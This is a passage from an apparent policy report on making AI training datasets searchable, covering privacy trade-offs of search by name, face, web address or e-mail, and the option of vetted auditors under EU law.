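The makers of LAION-5B went much further than any of these summaries by offering a search tool, CLIP retrieval, that returned the images best matching a typed description. They argued that people could use it to find their own pictures and have them removed. Hong and colleagues warn that others can use it to collect information about someone. The website is no longer available, but anybody can still download the code and run it.

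In 2022 an artist known as Lapine uploaded a photograph of her own face to Have I Been Trained?, a website for searching LAION-5B, and found pictures that her doctor had taken for her medical file. She would probably never have known they were there without the tool, but anyone else with a photograph of her could have made the same search.

The risk depends on what people can search by:

| Search by | Whom it helps | What others could do with it |
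|---|---|---|
| Name or description | Anyone whose name is in the text | Look up a neighbour or an applicant |
| Photograph of a face | Anyone pictured, even without a name | Identify strangers, as with Clearview |
| Web address | People who know where their data is | Little, since they must already know the page |
| E-mail address, with the answer sent only to that address | People whose address appears with their data | Little, unless they can read that person's e-mail |

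Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their details have leaked, uses the last method for especially sensitive leaks. Unlike a search by web address, this method would help Dr Okafor, as long as the CV gives the referee's e-mail address and not only a phone number. However, the developer would have to keep an index of e-mail addresses that it would otherwise have deleted, and a hacker could steal that index.

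Vetted auditors could examine a dataset without opening it to everyone. They could draw a random sample, check it by hand and publish only the totals, as Hong and colleagues did for CommonPool. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of very large online platforms, which must give approved researchers access to certain data. The AI Act gives researchers no such right to training data, although the AI Office can demand more detailed technical documentation than the public summary. Data protection authorities can demand access to the personal data itself under Article 58 GDPR.

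Auditing would also answer much of the trade-secret objection, because auditors can sign a confidentiality agreement. But a company that chooses both the auditors and the sample can steer the result. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased some of their work, apparently by accident. An auditor could tell the public that a dataset contains about 800,000 CVs, but Lindqvist would still need a search by web address to find out whether hers is included.
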